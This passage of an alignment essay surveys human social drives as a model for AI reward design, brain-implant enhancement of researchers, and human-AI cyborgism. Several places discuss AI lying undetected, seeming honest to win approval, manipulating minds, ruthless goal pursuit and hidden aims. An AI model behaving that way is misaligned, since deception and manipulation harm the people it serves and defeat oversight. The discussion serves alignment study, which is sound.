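Mice will also work for company. The Transmitter's *Social reward* describes a test in which one especially keen mouse poked its nose into a hole 350 times in an hour for a chance to meet another mouse. Livia Tomova and colleagues (2020) found similar evidence in humans. They kept 40 people alone for ten hours on one day and without food for ten hours on another. After isolation, a midbrain region involved in reward responded to pictures of people socialising much as it responded to pictures of food after fasting.

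These results fit the idea of a steering subsystem with social drives. They also fit Byrnes's guess that the other-person signal arises somewhere in the preoptic area, but this is weak evidence because that area is involved in so many kinds of social behaviour. The results also concern wanting company, which is different from caring how others feel.

Experiments on helping come closer to compassion. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put a free rat in an arena with a cagemate trapped in a small tube, which the free rat could open from outside. Over repeated sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 when the tube was empty or held a toy. In a 2014 follow-up, rats freed strangers of their own strain but not of an unfamiliar one. Rats raised from birth with another strain freed strangers of that strain but not of their own.

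That reversal suggests that if rats have an inborn drive to help, experience determines whom they help, as Byrnes's learned friend-or-enemy value would predict. But Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that the rescuers may simply want company, and Dulac's work on lonely mice makes that plausible. Byrnes offers another possibility, that rats find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding and don't need to read its feelings. He also found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rivals, which the spiteful half of the circuit would require.

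### Two other accounts of where values come from

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out a rival account, shard theory, in 2022. They share several of Byrnes's assumptions, including that the cortex starts out largely random and that the brain learns from rewards, but they think fairly simple rewards may be enough to produce human values. In their example, a baby drinks juice and gets a reward, which strengthens whatever thoughts led to the juice. Over time the baby acquires a "juice shard", a set of learned computations that become active when juice seems within reach and push the baby towards it. In their view, adult values are collections of such shards, each strongest in situations like those where it was rewarded before. Someone may be generous with friends and stingy at work because different shards are active.

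A small artificial network behaves somewhat like this. In 2023 Turner and colleagues studied one that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending on the maze. They also found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could send the network elsewhere by altering those parts. So at least one network acquired more than one goal from a single reward, though this is weak evidence about how an AI might acquire a value like compassion.

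The two theories differ most clearly over what happens when rewards stop supporting a value. Byrnes expects the brain to unlearn a desire that no longer predicts reward, so lasting kindness requires a drive that keeps rewarding it, even for kind thoughts about absent people. Pope and Turner expect established shards to protect themselves. For example, someone who values their family avoids situations that would weaken that attachment. Byrnes partly agrees, accepting that a learned value sometimes overrides reward. *Reward Function Design* gives two examples: people avoid addictive drugs although taking them would be rewarding, and some alcoholics take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

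If Pope and Turner are right, a sensible sequence of ordinary rewards might be enough to give an AI decent values. If Byrnes is right, the AI would gradually lose those values unless it also had something like the compassion circuit. People with psychopathic traits provide some evidence for Byrnes's view. They often grow up in ordinary societies and understand other people well, yet care little about them, which suggests that ordinary experience isn't enough without the right drives. This evidence isn't decisive, because their early lives and rewards may have differed in ways nobody measured.

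The third account is the claim about innate moral structure that *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky without citing a source. The closest match is probably his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, which rejects the idea that developers could make an AI kind by raising it with love. The essay argues that a kind upbringing is likely to make children kind only because evolution gave them complicated machinery that responds to it that way. An AI without that machinery might respond to the same upbringing in any way, so copying the parents' behaviour is like taking a lever from a machine, bolting it to a wall and expecting it to work.

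This argument is about what upbringing can't do, and doesn't explain much about the innate machinery. It supports the workshop's idea of building innate structure into an AI, and is a reason not to try human-like training without that structure. Byrnes's circuit is one candidate for the machinery. Shard theory implies that the machinery may be simpler than Yudkowsky supposes.

### Writing the reward function

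Even if neuroscientists knew exactly how human social drives work, an engineer would still have to write a reward function and choose a training history for an AI that learns like a brain. Byrnes doesn't expect social drives to appear by default. An AI may need a drive like curiosity to become intelligent, but highly capable people with little sympathy show that intelligence doesn't require social drives.

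In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes describes a design in which the engineer would give an AI the human-like drives for sympathy and approval but leave out those for schadenfreude and provocation. The AI would also need three abilities.

The AI must have concepts of human emotions that the reward function can recognise. One option is to give the AI emotions of its own and let it apply them to others, as Ana does with Zoe. Byrnes leans towards having the AI learn about emotions by watching people, after which the programmers look inside it and label the relevant concepts.

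It must also use those concepts when it encounters people. Ordinary software can already detect faces and speech, so the engineer could use it in place of the brainstem's detectors.

Finally, the AI must have experiences that trigger the rewards. Watching videos could trigger the sympathy reward, but the approval reward requires somebody to judge the AI, so it would also solve problems for people and hear what they thought of the result. Unlike the parents of a teenager, the engineer could choose whose approval counts.

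Most reward functions in use respond only to behaviour or its results, so they give an AI that lies without getting caught the same reward as one that never lies. A sympathy reward would respond to what the AI is thinking. It would penalise the AI for thinking of a plan that would hurt someone, whether or not anybody found out. As with the fear of spiders, the engineer would stop the part that recognises people's feelings from learning when no people were present, so that the AI couldn't gradually learn to disregard absent people.

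That last step is hard because a label fixed to one of the AI's concepts may stop fitting as the AI learns and its concepts change. But if the label keeps adapting, the AI's own learning may shift it towards whatever produces the most reward, such as an idea of happiness that is easy to satisfy. Humans have a similar problem and apparently handle it well enough, but they don't become vastly more knowledgeable within weeks.

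Byrnes's most specific proposal concerns honesty. An AI that mainly wants people's approval will probably learn to seem honest rather than be honest, because seeming honest is easier to learn and earns the same praise. Byrnes would instead make the AI strongly dislike confusion and delight in understanding. It would come to admire people who share these tastes, then take pride in being like them, and so want to tell the truth even when the truth is unwelcome. Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", admits that it resembles Byrnes, and says that nobody starting from scratch would design anything so convoluted. Nobody has built even a small version, so nobody knows whether it would be stable.

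### Does any of this apply to language models?

This applies less directly to language models than to the AI Byrnes has in mind. A language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict human text, so it can pick up the behaviour of compassionate people without having anything like the circuit that produced it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Byrnes attributes today's models' fairly decent conduct to this imitation. Brains have no equivalent of it, because predicting what another person will say doesn't by itself make one say it.

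Byrnes doesn't find this very reassuring, arguing that imitation can take an AI only so far beyond what people already know, and that going much further requires it to search for whatever actions achieve a goal. Byrnes expects developers either to make language models do this or to replace them with something that does. In both cases, the influence of imitation would fade and the AI would become ruthless unless someone had designed a reward that prevents it. *Foom & Doom 2* had already warned in 2025 that many of the reasons to feel good about current language models were becoming less applicable.

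People dispute how far this has gone. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they used to, and one commenter on the February essay objected that Byrnes relies on older evidence that it contributes little. In July Byrnes published another essay arguing that language models still get most of their abilities from imitation. The same commenter's better objection was that a model that starts by imitating humans may keep human-like goals as reinforcement learning makes it more capable, just as people pursue long-term plans without becoming ruthless. Byrnes's reply mostly addressed whether models can keep learning for very long periods, which leaves that possibility open.

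If reinforcement learning comes to dominate, the study of social drives becomes more relevant to language models. A commenter on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* described language model training as imitation supplying many possible behaviours and reinforcement learning selecting among them. Some developers already base the reward on a written description of good character, which another model uses to judge the answers. Engineers could borrow ideas from the brain for that reward without rebuilding the rest of the brain. But the judging model is usually given only what the first model wrote, so this reward, like others for behaviour, can't directly reflect what happens inside the model.

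### Human drives in an inhuman position

Even a perfect copy of human drives might not produce human values, because an AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people of roughly equal power. Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, because it would try to give people as much pleasure as possible, and the most effective way might be to strap them to tables and drug them. In people, the desire for approval restrains this tendency. Most of us would not force a contented life on an unhappy friend, partly because we would be ashamed to.

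Approval may itself depend on a balance of power, though. Byrnes's July notes present this as a debate between an imaginary pessimist and optimist. The pessimist points out that many people stay honest because they imagine getting caught, and that an AI clever enough never to get caught would lack this motive. Worse, it could win unlimited admiration by altering people's minds. The optimist replies that people also behave well for the sake of Jesus or a fictional hero, whom they can't manipulate. They take pride in what they are, and that pride doesn't depend on an audience. Byrnes concludes that virtue can survive great differences in power, but only under certain conditions.

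The pessimist has the better evidence. People with unchecked power over others often treat them badly, even though most who gain such power presumably began with normal drives. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore as a leader who stayed fairly humble, but Lee still had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments.

Byrnes also considers how strong sympathy should be. Sympathy that is too strong overwhelms everything else, and sympathy that is too weak has no effect, but this doesn't guarantee a useful range in between. The strength at which sympathy begins to matter could also be the strength at which it takes over, and a setting that works for a less capable AI might fail once the AI has many more ways to act on its sympathy.

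A more basic objection comes from ordinary human behaviour, since people with normal sympathy can fail to feel it. According to *Social drives 1*, they may not think about the sufferer, may not see them as a person, may regard them as an enemy or as unimportant, or may persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Sympathy even encourages looking away, because another person's pain is unpleasant and doing so makes the feeling stop. Byrnes suggests that approval helps keep people from always looking away, since they like to think of themselves as compassionate.

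Leaving out spite would remove only one of these failures. An AI with sympathy would still have a motive to avoid noticing suffering, and might be better than people at finding excuses. The engineer could remove the unpleasant half of sympathy and reward the AI only for other people's happiness, but then it would have no motive to attend to someone in pain unless it expected to make them happier.

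The AI might also make the opposite error and care about things that have no feelings, such as teddy bears, spending resources on them that people need. Humans decide what deserves care largely by copying people they admire. Many slave owners presumably had ordinary drives and loved their families, and the approval they received came from other slave owners. The values of an AI with the same drives would depend just as heavily on whose approval it learned to seek, so its developers would still have to decide whose values it should learn.

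## Could neurotechnology make people better at solving alignment?

The enhancement route tries to improve the people working on AI rather than the AI itself. No existing device does this to a useful degree. Weak electrical stimulation gives healthy people small gains on laboratory memory tests, and memory implants have mostly helped patients whose memory was already impaired. The best-known brain-to-brain link conveyed less information in a whole session than a speaker does in a third of a second. An implant that added huge numbers of connections to the brain might do much more, but nobody has built one, and AI could become far more capable before anyone does.

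### Why cleverer researchers might help

If alignment is hard mainly because nobody has had the right ideas, people who think better, or who share ideas more easily, are more likely to solve it in time. Hiring more people of ordinary ability would help less, because some problems can't be solved just by adding people.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, takes this argument furthest. Benson-Tilsen thinks that handling advanced AI safely will require solving philosophical problems that people alive today can't solve in the few decades available, and proposes creating many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. On a normal curve, that is about one person in 10^12, so there is roughly a 1% chance that anyone among the eight billion people alive is that able. Nobody knows whether ability follows a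 normal curve that far out, and no test could measure it, so the figure is best read as "far cleverer than anyone now living".

Enhancement would also have to help alignment more than it helps AI development. Suppose alignment would take 20 years at today's pace and dangerous AI would take 10. If enhancement doubles everyone's pace, the figures become 10 and 5, and the dangerous AI still arrives first. niplav makes this objection, and adds that many of the people building AI are already very intelligent, so they may lack wisdom instead. On the other hand, enhancement might speed up alignment theory more, because it needs mostly thought, while AI development also needs chips and electricity. Benson-Tilsen expects amplification to reduce the risk overall, but published the reasoning in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) partly to attract counterarguments.

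### Stimulation from outside the skull

The cheapest candidate is transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a steady current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. The current makes the neurons underneath slightly more or less ready to fire. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. Everyone did the same mental training, with either real or sham stimulation. The tests measured working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time.

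A related method uses an alternating current to try to strengthen the brain's own rhythms. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) pooled 56 studies with 1,797 participants. The table gives each effect as the difference between real and sham stimulation, in standard deviations.

| Stimulation | Outcome | Studies | Average effect | 95% interval |
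|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct current with training | All working memory tests | 23 | 0.19 | 0.06 to 0.32 |
| Direct current with training | Tasks practised in training | 9 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.67 |
| Direct current with training | Tasks not practised | 19 | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
| Alternating current | Cognitive performance | 50 | 0.16 | 0.11 to 0.21 |
| Alternating current | Reaction time | 18 | 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.18 |

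An effect size of 0.19 means the average person given real stimulation does better than about 58% of the sham group, compared with 50% if stimulation had no effect. On a test scaled like IQ, that is about three points.

The third row, which covers unpractised tasks, matters most for alignment, because getting better at a particular memory game is not useful in itself for alignment research. The effect in that row is small enough that it could be zero, although the difference between practised and unpractised tasks was not statistically significant either.

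Even these figures may be too high. Wang and colleagues rated only one of 40 sets of results as having a low risk of bias. They also cite large trials in which stimulation did not consistently add to the benefits of training, and a preregistered replication that found no improvement in visual working memory. Lee and colleagues found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. *Meta-analysis of variance in tDCS effects on response inhibition* reports similar weaknesses in research on a different mental ability. Most samples were small, and researchers had preregistered only five of 53 studies.

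The most promising alternating current in Lee and colleagues' analysis was in the theta range, about four to seven cycles per second. Ociepka, Chinta and colleagues (2024), in *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation*, tested it on 62 healthy young people and found that it didn't help on any of three tasks. One measured recall, which they considered a more standard test of working memory than the tasks used most often. The other two measured attention control and the ability to relate pieces of information to each other.

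Magnetic stimulation, which uses a pulsed coil to induce a current in the brain, has had a similar history. In 2014 Joel Voss's group reported that several days of stimulation improved healthy adults' memory for pairings of faces and words. In 2020 Joshua Hendrikse and colleagues found that repeated sessions changed the connections between brain regions but did not improve this kind of memory.

Focused ultrasound can reach deeper into the brain and target areas more precisely, but there is less evidence about its effects on thinking. In 2014 Wynn Legon and colleagues aimed it at the part of the cortex that handles touch, and healthy volunteers became better at telling similar sensations on the hand apart. That is still far from an improvement in reasoning.

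Benson-Tilsen briefly dismisses magnetic stimulation and ultrasound, arguing that they might free someone from a bad mental state but won't raise the limit on their insight, since people sometimes think at their best without any help. This seems too quick, because a researcher who reached peak form twice as often might get a good deal more done. But no trial has measured such an effect, and sleep or coffee would be obvious alternatives.

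### Memory implants

Implants can act on memory more directly. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, helps form memories. In the first human trial of a hippocampal memory implant, researchers modelled the firing patterns of neurons in each patient's hippocampus and used the model to stimulate the same region. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, reports that the eight patients' scores on a short-term memory task rose by about 35%. It is not yet clear whether the effect extends to larger groups and other tasks.

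In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memories of particular kinds of things. Their 14 participants had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The researchers recorded hippocampal activity while each person looked at pictures from five categories, such as animals and tools. For each category, they worked out a pattern of activity and removed whatever it shared with the other four. In a later session, they replayed the animal pattern while the person looked at a new animal, then tested whether the person recognised that picture.

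Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with roughly one combination in seven improving and one in thirteen getting worse. Nearly all the improvement occurred among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. In that group, 37.9% of combinations changed, with more than four gains for every loss.

This is encouraging for patients, but an alignment researcher with a normal memory is more like the participants who gained little. The losses are also more worrying for a healthy person, who has more to lose. Simple high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus, which isn't adjusted to brain activity, often makes memory worse.

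Better recall might not help much with alignment, because researchers can write things down. niplav mentions a more useful possibility, a working memory that holds eleven items instead of about seven. No implant has achieved this, but it might let someone follow an argument too complicated to keep in mind now.

### What BrainNet sent

The workshop's main example of enhancement was brain-to-brain communication, which already exists in a very limited sense. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (2014), Rao, Stocco and colleagues used EEG to detect when one person imagined a movement, then sent a magnetic pulse to a second person's motor cortex, which caused the movement needed in a computer game.

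The same group later connected three people. In *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019), they played a game like Tetris in which two "senders" could see the falling block and the gap it had to fill. The "receiver" controlled the block but couldn't see the gap. Each round went as follows.

1. Each sender decides whether the block needs turning.
2. To answer yes, the sender looks at a light flashing 17 times a second. To answer no, they look at one flashing 15 times a second. The visual cortex follows the flashing, so EEG can show which light the sender is watching.
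3. The software sends the answer over the internet to a magnetic coil at the back of the receiver's head. For yes, the pulse makes the receiver see a brief flash of light that isn't there. For no, the receiver sees nothing.
4. The receiver combines the two senders' answers and replies by looking at one of two flashing lights.

The senders then saw what the receiver had chosen and could send a correction. Five groups of three people played 16 trials each and got 81.25% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

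Each sender therefore transmitted only a yes or a no, in a code that everyone had agreed on beforehand, and a lamp on the receiver's desk could have conveyed the same information. The software was set to corrupt one sender's answers in ten of the 16 trials. The receivers learned to rely on the other sender, though people could presumably learn to do the same if the answers came from two lamps.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much information each signal conveyed, with a maximum of one bit. The reliable sender conveyed 0.336 bits per signal and the unreliable one 0.051, and the researchers' correction for the small number of trials would lower both figures by 0.045. Even without the correction, the reliable sender conveyed about 11 bits over the 32 signals in a session, an amount that speech conveys in under a third of a second.

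Experiments on rats have gone further, because researchers can implant electrodes in both the sending and the receiving animal. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation*, a 2019 review, describes one in which Deadwyler and colleagues recorded patterns of hippocampal activity from trained rats and delivered them to untrained rats, which then performed better on a memory task. This is closer to passing on knowledge, but the rats were learning the same simple task, whereas two alignment researchers would want to share an idea that one of them has just had.

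### The case for a million connections

Benson-Tilsen's main proposal for electrodes, described in *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022), is to use one set to detect when neurons fire and send the signal by wire or radio to a second set, which stimulates neurons elsewhere in the same brain. No computer interprets the signals, because programmers don't know what calculation would be useful to a brain, while neurons already learn to use each other's signals.

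The argument that this could raise intelligence is that the brain may have fewer long-range connections than it could use, and metal wires might supply more of them in less space. Long-range wiring, called white matter, takes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. It uses a lot of energy and space, so evolution is unlikely to have favoured it unless communication between distant areas helped people think. The fastest fibres are also thick, which limits how many fit in a skull.

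However, the brain already has a great many internal connections. The corpus callosum, which joins its two halves, contains more than 200 million fibres, so a 1% increase would require more than two million new ones. Benson-Tilsen guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections, and estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000.

Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes. A newer chip described by Stanford Bio-X has 65,536, and it can stimulate through 16,384 channels but record from only 1,024 at a time. Each new connection needs at least one channel to record and one to stimulate, so this chip could provide about 1,024 connections at once, a thousandth of the target. It also sits on the brain's surface, where each electrode picks up many neurons. If channel counts doubled every 7.4 years, as the number of recorded neurons has historically,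 a thousandfold increase would take until about 2100.

Brain damage may not rule out implants with a million electrodes. Benson-Tilsen worries about destroying something like 0.1% of the neurons in the cortex, or about 16 million. A million recording electrodes would destroy far fewer than that if they did as little damage per electrode as Neuropixels probes, but they would destroy 200 million if they did as much as the Utah array. Stimulating electrodes would add to the damage. Another approach is to grow the connections. TIME describes a "biohybrid" implant with stem cells that would grow into the brain and connect to its neurons.

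The figure of a million is a guess and may be too high for some purposes. Only about 6,000 fibres may link a typical pair of areas in the same half of the brain, so a few thousand artificial ones could match a natural pathway. Benson-Tilsen suggests that tens of thousands might be enough to join areas that have little or no direct connection now. For example, signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and abstract thought, could go to the visual cortex, so that a person might learn to see patterns in their own thinking.

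Linking two people's brains might also take far fewer than a million connections, perhaps around 10,000. Benson-Tilsen thinks this makes it worth trying, but isn't sure the pair would be much better at philosophy than two people talking.

These connections may also not work at all. The brain may already have all the long connections it can use. Electrodes deliver crude pulses, which may be able to excite a neuron but not quiet it, and they don't return the feedback that helps natural connections learn. *Prosthetic connectivity* calls the idea "pure speculation" and advises against trying it without much more study, including many animal trials.

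In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom was sceptical that brain implants would make people more intelligent. He argued that surgery is risky and that healthy people can get most of the benefits from devices outside the skull. The eyes already take in about ten million bits per second, so the hard part is making sense of the data, a task that occupies most of the brain. Speeding up that task would mean replacing most of the brain, which amounts to building an AI. Bostrom also doubted that people could exchange thoughts directly, because each brain represents ideas in its own way.

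These are good objections to an implant that feeds in facts from a computer, but they are weaker against extra connections within one brain, which are meant to improve how the brain makes sense of things. As niplav points out, Bostrom was also asking whether implants could produce superintelligence. A much smaller improvement might still help with alignment.

### Genes instead of electrodes

Benson-Tilsen considers genetic methods much more promising than implants. Researchers can already combine the small effects of many genetic variants into a score that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, a little over a third. So an embryo whose score was ten standard deviations above average would have an expected IQ about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average.

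Nobody can make such an embryo yet. By the same arithmetic, parents who choose the highest-scoring of ten ordinary embryos would gain at most about six points, because siblings differ less than strangers do. The gain would probably be smaller still, because the scores predict differences between siblings less well. Larger gains would require heavy editing or repeated selection in cells grown in a laboratory. The main obstacle is getting the altered cell's DNA into the chemical state that an embryo needs to develop normally. The 50-point figure also assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up in combinations that no living person has.

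Even if all of this worked, someone born in 2032 would be unlikely to contribute to alignment research before the early 2050s, and might choose a different career. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait, but Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that it could raise intelligence by at most two or three standard deviations, because genes exert much of their effect on intelligence during development.

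### Keeping up with AI

In March 2023 the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb argued in *We have to Upgrade* that people can have a good future only by becoming superintelligent themselves. He estimated that the necessary technology was about 15 years away and that people would keep control of AI for about six, so they would lose control around 2029, before the technology arrived around 2038. One commenter called even 15 years wildly optimistic, because a method that already worked in chimpanzees might need that long to get through human testing.

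Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, raised a more basic objection in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (2023). He argued that once AI systems do AI research, they will keep improving while human brains stay much the same. Enhanced people could therefore keep up for only a few weeks or months, and the machine would soon do nearly all the work in any combination of human and machine.

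niplav's version of the objection is easy to put in numbers. If enhancement multiplies people's abilities by k, and the abilities of AI double every T months, the enhancement makes up for

T × log₂(k) months

of AI progress. With T = 6, a twofold improvement lasts six months and an eightfold one lasts 18. Ability doesn't really have a single scale, but the general point holds for any one-off gain in a race against something that keeps growing.

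Shulman concludes that enhancement would have to help by improving early decisions, above all by getting the first very capable AI systems aligned. This is a much easier standard to meet, since a gain that lasts six months could be enough if it prevents one disastrous mistake in that time. But the enhancement has to be in use before those systems are built, and Shulman expects little by then, partly because differences in ability depend so much on early brain development. Shulman also suggests a use that doesn't require increasing intelligence: American and Chinese leaders could let each other use brain recordings to check that they are telling the truth about an AI treaty.

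Some people reply that AI development should be delayed. One commenter on McCaleb's essay wanted a delay of about 20 years and thought lengthening it would be easier than speeding up enhancement. The commenter had left a neuroscience doctorate for machine learning and later turned to AI safety. Benson-Tilsen sees delay and enhancement as complementary, since a delay only helps if people use it to find a way out.

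This reply assumes that governments could enforce a pause for decades, even though chips and algorithms outside the restricted projects might keep improving. If the plan depends on genetic methods, the pause would have to last until about 20 years after those methods work. The reply also assumes that enhanced people would choose to work on alignment and would be no more reckless than the rest of us. A pause would give ordinary researchers the same 20 years, so the case for enhancement depends on them not solving alignment in that time.

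## What does combining human and AI thinking add?

People usually do better with an AI model than without one. But in experiments that also tested the model by itself, the person and model together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Brain implants are unlikely to change this soon, because current ones convey words more slowly than speech.

Soft cyborgism needs only a computer and a language model, so almost all the evidence about it comes from people at keyboards.

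### Steering a simulator

Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous writer Janus set out the soft version in their 2023 essay *Cyborgism*. They wanted alignment researchers to work with base models, which only continue text. They called such a model a simulator because it can continue a text in the voice of almost any character without trying to bring about a particular ending. An agent, by contrast, chooses its actions to reach a goal.

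Janus had built a program called Loom for working this way with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A session goes roughly as follows.

1. The person writes an opening, such as the start of a discussion between alignment researchers.
2. The model writes several continuations from the same point. Janus usually asked for fewer than five, but sometimes for a hundred or more.
3. The person reads them, picks one and perhaps changes a few words.
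4. The model writes a new batch from a point further on, usually within a paragraph.
5. Loom stores the rejected branches in a tree, so the person can go back and try another.

Janus's largest tree of text was about 10,000 pages long, and its longest branch was about 300. Janus wrote very little of this by hand and guided the text mostly by choosing which branches to continue.

Picking one of N continuations conveys at most log₂(N) bits, which is 2.3 bits for five continuations and 6.6 for a hundred. Someone who makes five choices a page, with five continuations each time, contributes about 3,500 bits over 300 pages. At one bit per character, the text contains about 600,000 bits, so the person has supplied well under 1% of the information. That can still be enough to set the direction, but such a small share makes it hard to tell how much of the thinking is the person's. Janus found the control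 surprisingly precise, and also wrote that far more seemed to come out of the system than went in.

### Why the person supplies the goals

The base models of 2023 lost coherence in long documents, mixed up fact and fiction, and didn't pursue goals. Developers saw these as faults to repair. Kees and Janus argued that each repair would add something a dangerous agent needs, so alignment researchers should leave the faults in place and provide the goals, continuity and grounding in reality themselves. *the compleat cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the subject, explains that the aim is to use a model's intelligence while people keep control of its agency.

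Some of the faults are useful when a person chooses among several continuations. If one continuation in twenty contains a good idea, a batch of five has a 23% chance of including at least one, and a batch of 50 has a 92% chance. Erratic output is fine as long as somebody discards the bad parts. However, that person has to recognise the good idea, which is often the difficult part of alignment research.

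Kees and Janus also objected to working with models trained with RLHF. They thought this training narrows what a model will write and gives it something like preferences, which influence the researcher's thinking in ways nobody can inspect.

Janus used GPT-3 intensively for about six months and admitted that it had not helped much directly, because the model was too weak. The benefits were mostly indirect. In 2020, for example, Janus wrote about getting models to reason step by step, two years before the technique became widely known. This is one enthusiast's account, so it can't show what other researchers would gain.

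The safety argument is also weaker now that developers have built agents. An alignment researcher who uses only base models no longer delays the development of agents by much. A weaker version still holds. If an AI has aims that its makers don't know about, it has fewer chances to pursue them when a person approves every paragraph than when it works alone for a day.

### What would an implant add to a keyboard?

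Kees and Janus end their list of future steps with hardware. They suggest using EEG to give the model a richer signal than text, tracking the user's eyes, and showing information in an augmented-reality display. They label all this extremely speculative. A commenter on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* briefly looked into this kind of hard cyborgism but gave up because they expected advanced AI to arrive before the research could get far.

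The merge that Sam Altman and Elon Musk have promoted is a more ambitious version of the same idea. Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so humans and AI should form one team. In his view, this could mean putting electrodes in the brain or just becoming close friends with a chatbot. Musk's company Neuralink has focused more on bandwidth, the rate at which information passes between a person and a machine.

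Bandwidth alone can't do what Altman wants, since two parties can exchange information quickly and still disagree. But more bandwidth might make a person a more useful partner. The table gives measured rates, assuming five letters per word and one bit per letter. The handwriting figure comes from an implant that Willett and colleagues tested in 2021, which decoded a paralysed man's attempts to write by hand at 90 characters a minute. The two speech implants are one that Metzger and colleagues built and one that a participant in Card and colleagues' study used at home.

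| Channel | Words per minute | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant | 18 | 1.5 |
| Typing on a keyboard | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant, home use | 56 | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, Metzger and colleagues | 78 | 6.5 |
| Conversation | 150 | 12.5 |

The last row differs from the usual figure of 39 bits per second for speech because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech and about 13 for the words. The figure for words agrees well with the table.

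A speech implant can let a paralysed person communicate faster than many people type, but a healthy researcher can already do that by dictating.

Better implants may not let people communicate much faster. Zheng and Meister surveyed a wide range of human activities and found that people convey only about 10 bits per second in most of them. They counted only differences that affect the outcome, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, argues that much of the limit comes from how quickly people form and choose what to express. More electrodes would make decoding more accurate, but they wouldn't make anyone decide faster. A decoder might also detect a word that the user was only considering, and the user would then have to spend time confirming or rejecting it.

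Some researchers dispute the figure of 10 bits, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes. The figure is also based on what people do with their bodies, and Jiang accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings could lie behind that behaviour, though nobody has measured one.

The slow part of cyborgism is reading. Five continuations of 100 words each take about two minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and clicking on the best one takes about a second. An implant that made the click instantaneous would save less than 1% of the time. The implant also couldn't detect a person's opinion of a passage they hadn't read yet. Feeding text straight into the brain would help only if people could understand it faster, but comprehension already suffers when people read faster than about 45 bits per second.

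An implant might add information that the person wouldn't bother to type, such as a moment of confusion. A model could use that to explain itself again. But a "please explain" button would serve much of the same purpose, and nobody appears to have compared the two.

### When the pair beats the machine

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine experiments on people working with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI outperformed about 70% of those without it.

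Only 171 of those results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. In these, the human-AI pair scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the two partners working alone. Results varied greatly between experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. But their conventional 2024 analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies, also found a loss, of 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this earlier loss disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, which makes the larger loss in the newer analysis more interesting.

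The result depends most on whether the human or the AI is better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the pairs in the 2024 analysis beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the human, and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. In one of the experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For another, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) reports 55% for people, 73% for the AI and 69% for the pair.

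Some arithmetic shows why a weaker partner does harm. Suppose the AI answers a yes-or-no question and a person has the final say. The AI is right a share a of the time. The person wrongly overturns a share u of its right answers and corrects a share v of its wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is then

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)v,

which is higher than a only if v/u is greater than a/(1 − a). When the AI is right 73% of the time, the person has to be 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. When it is right 95% of the time, they have to be 19 times as likely. The person can stay exactly as good as before and still become a liability as the AI improves.

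This applies to people who check an AI's answers, whereas cyborgism is meant to be more collaborative. Some evidence supports the hope that collaboration works better. In the 2024 analysis, pairs tended to lose performance on decisions but gain it when they created something, such as a piece of text. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though they warn that other features of those experiments could explain the difference.

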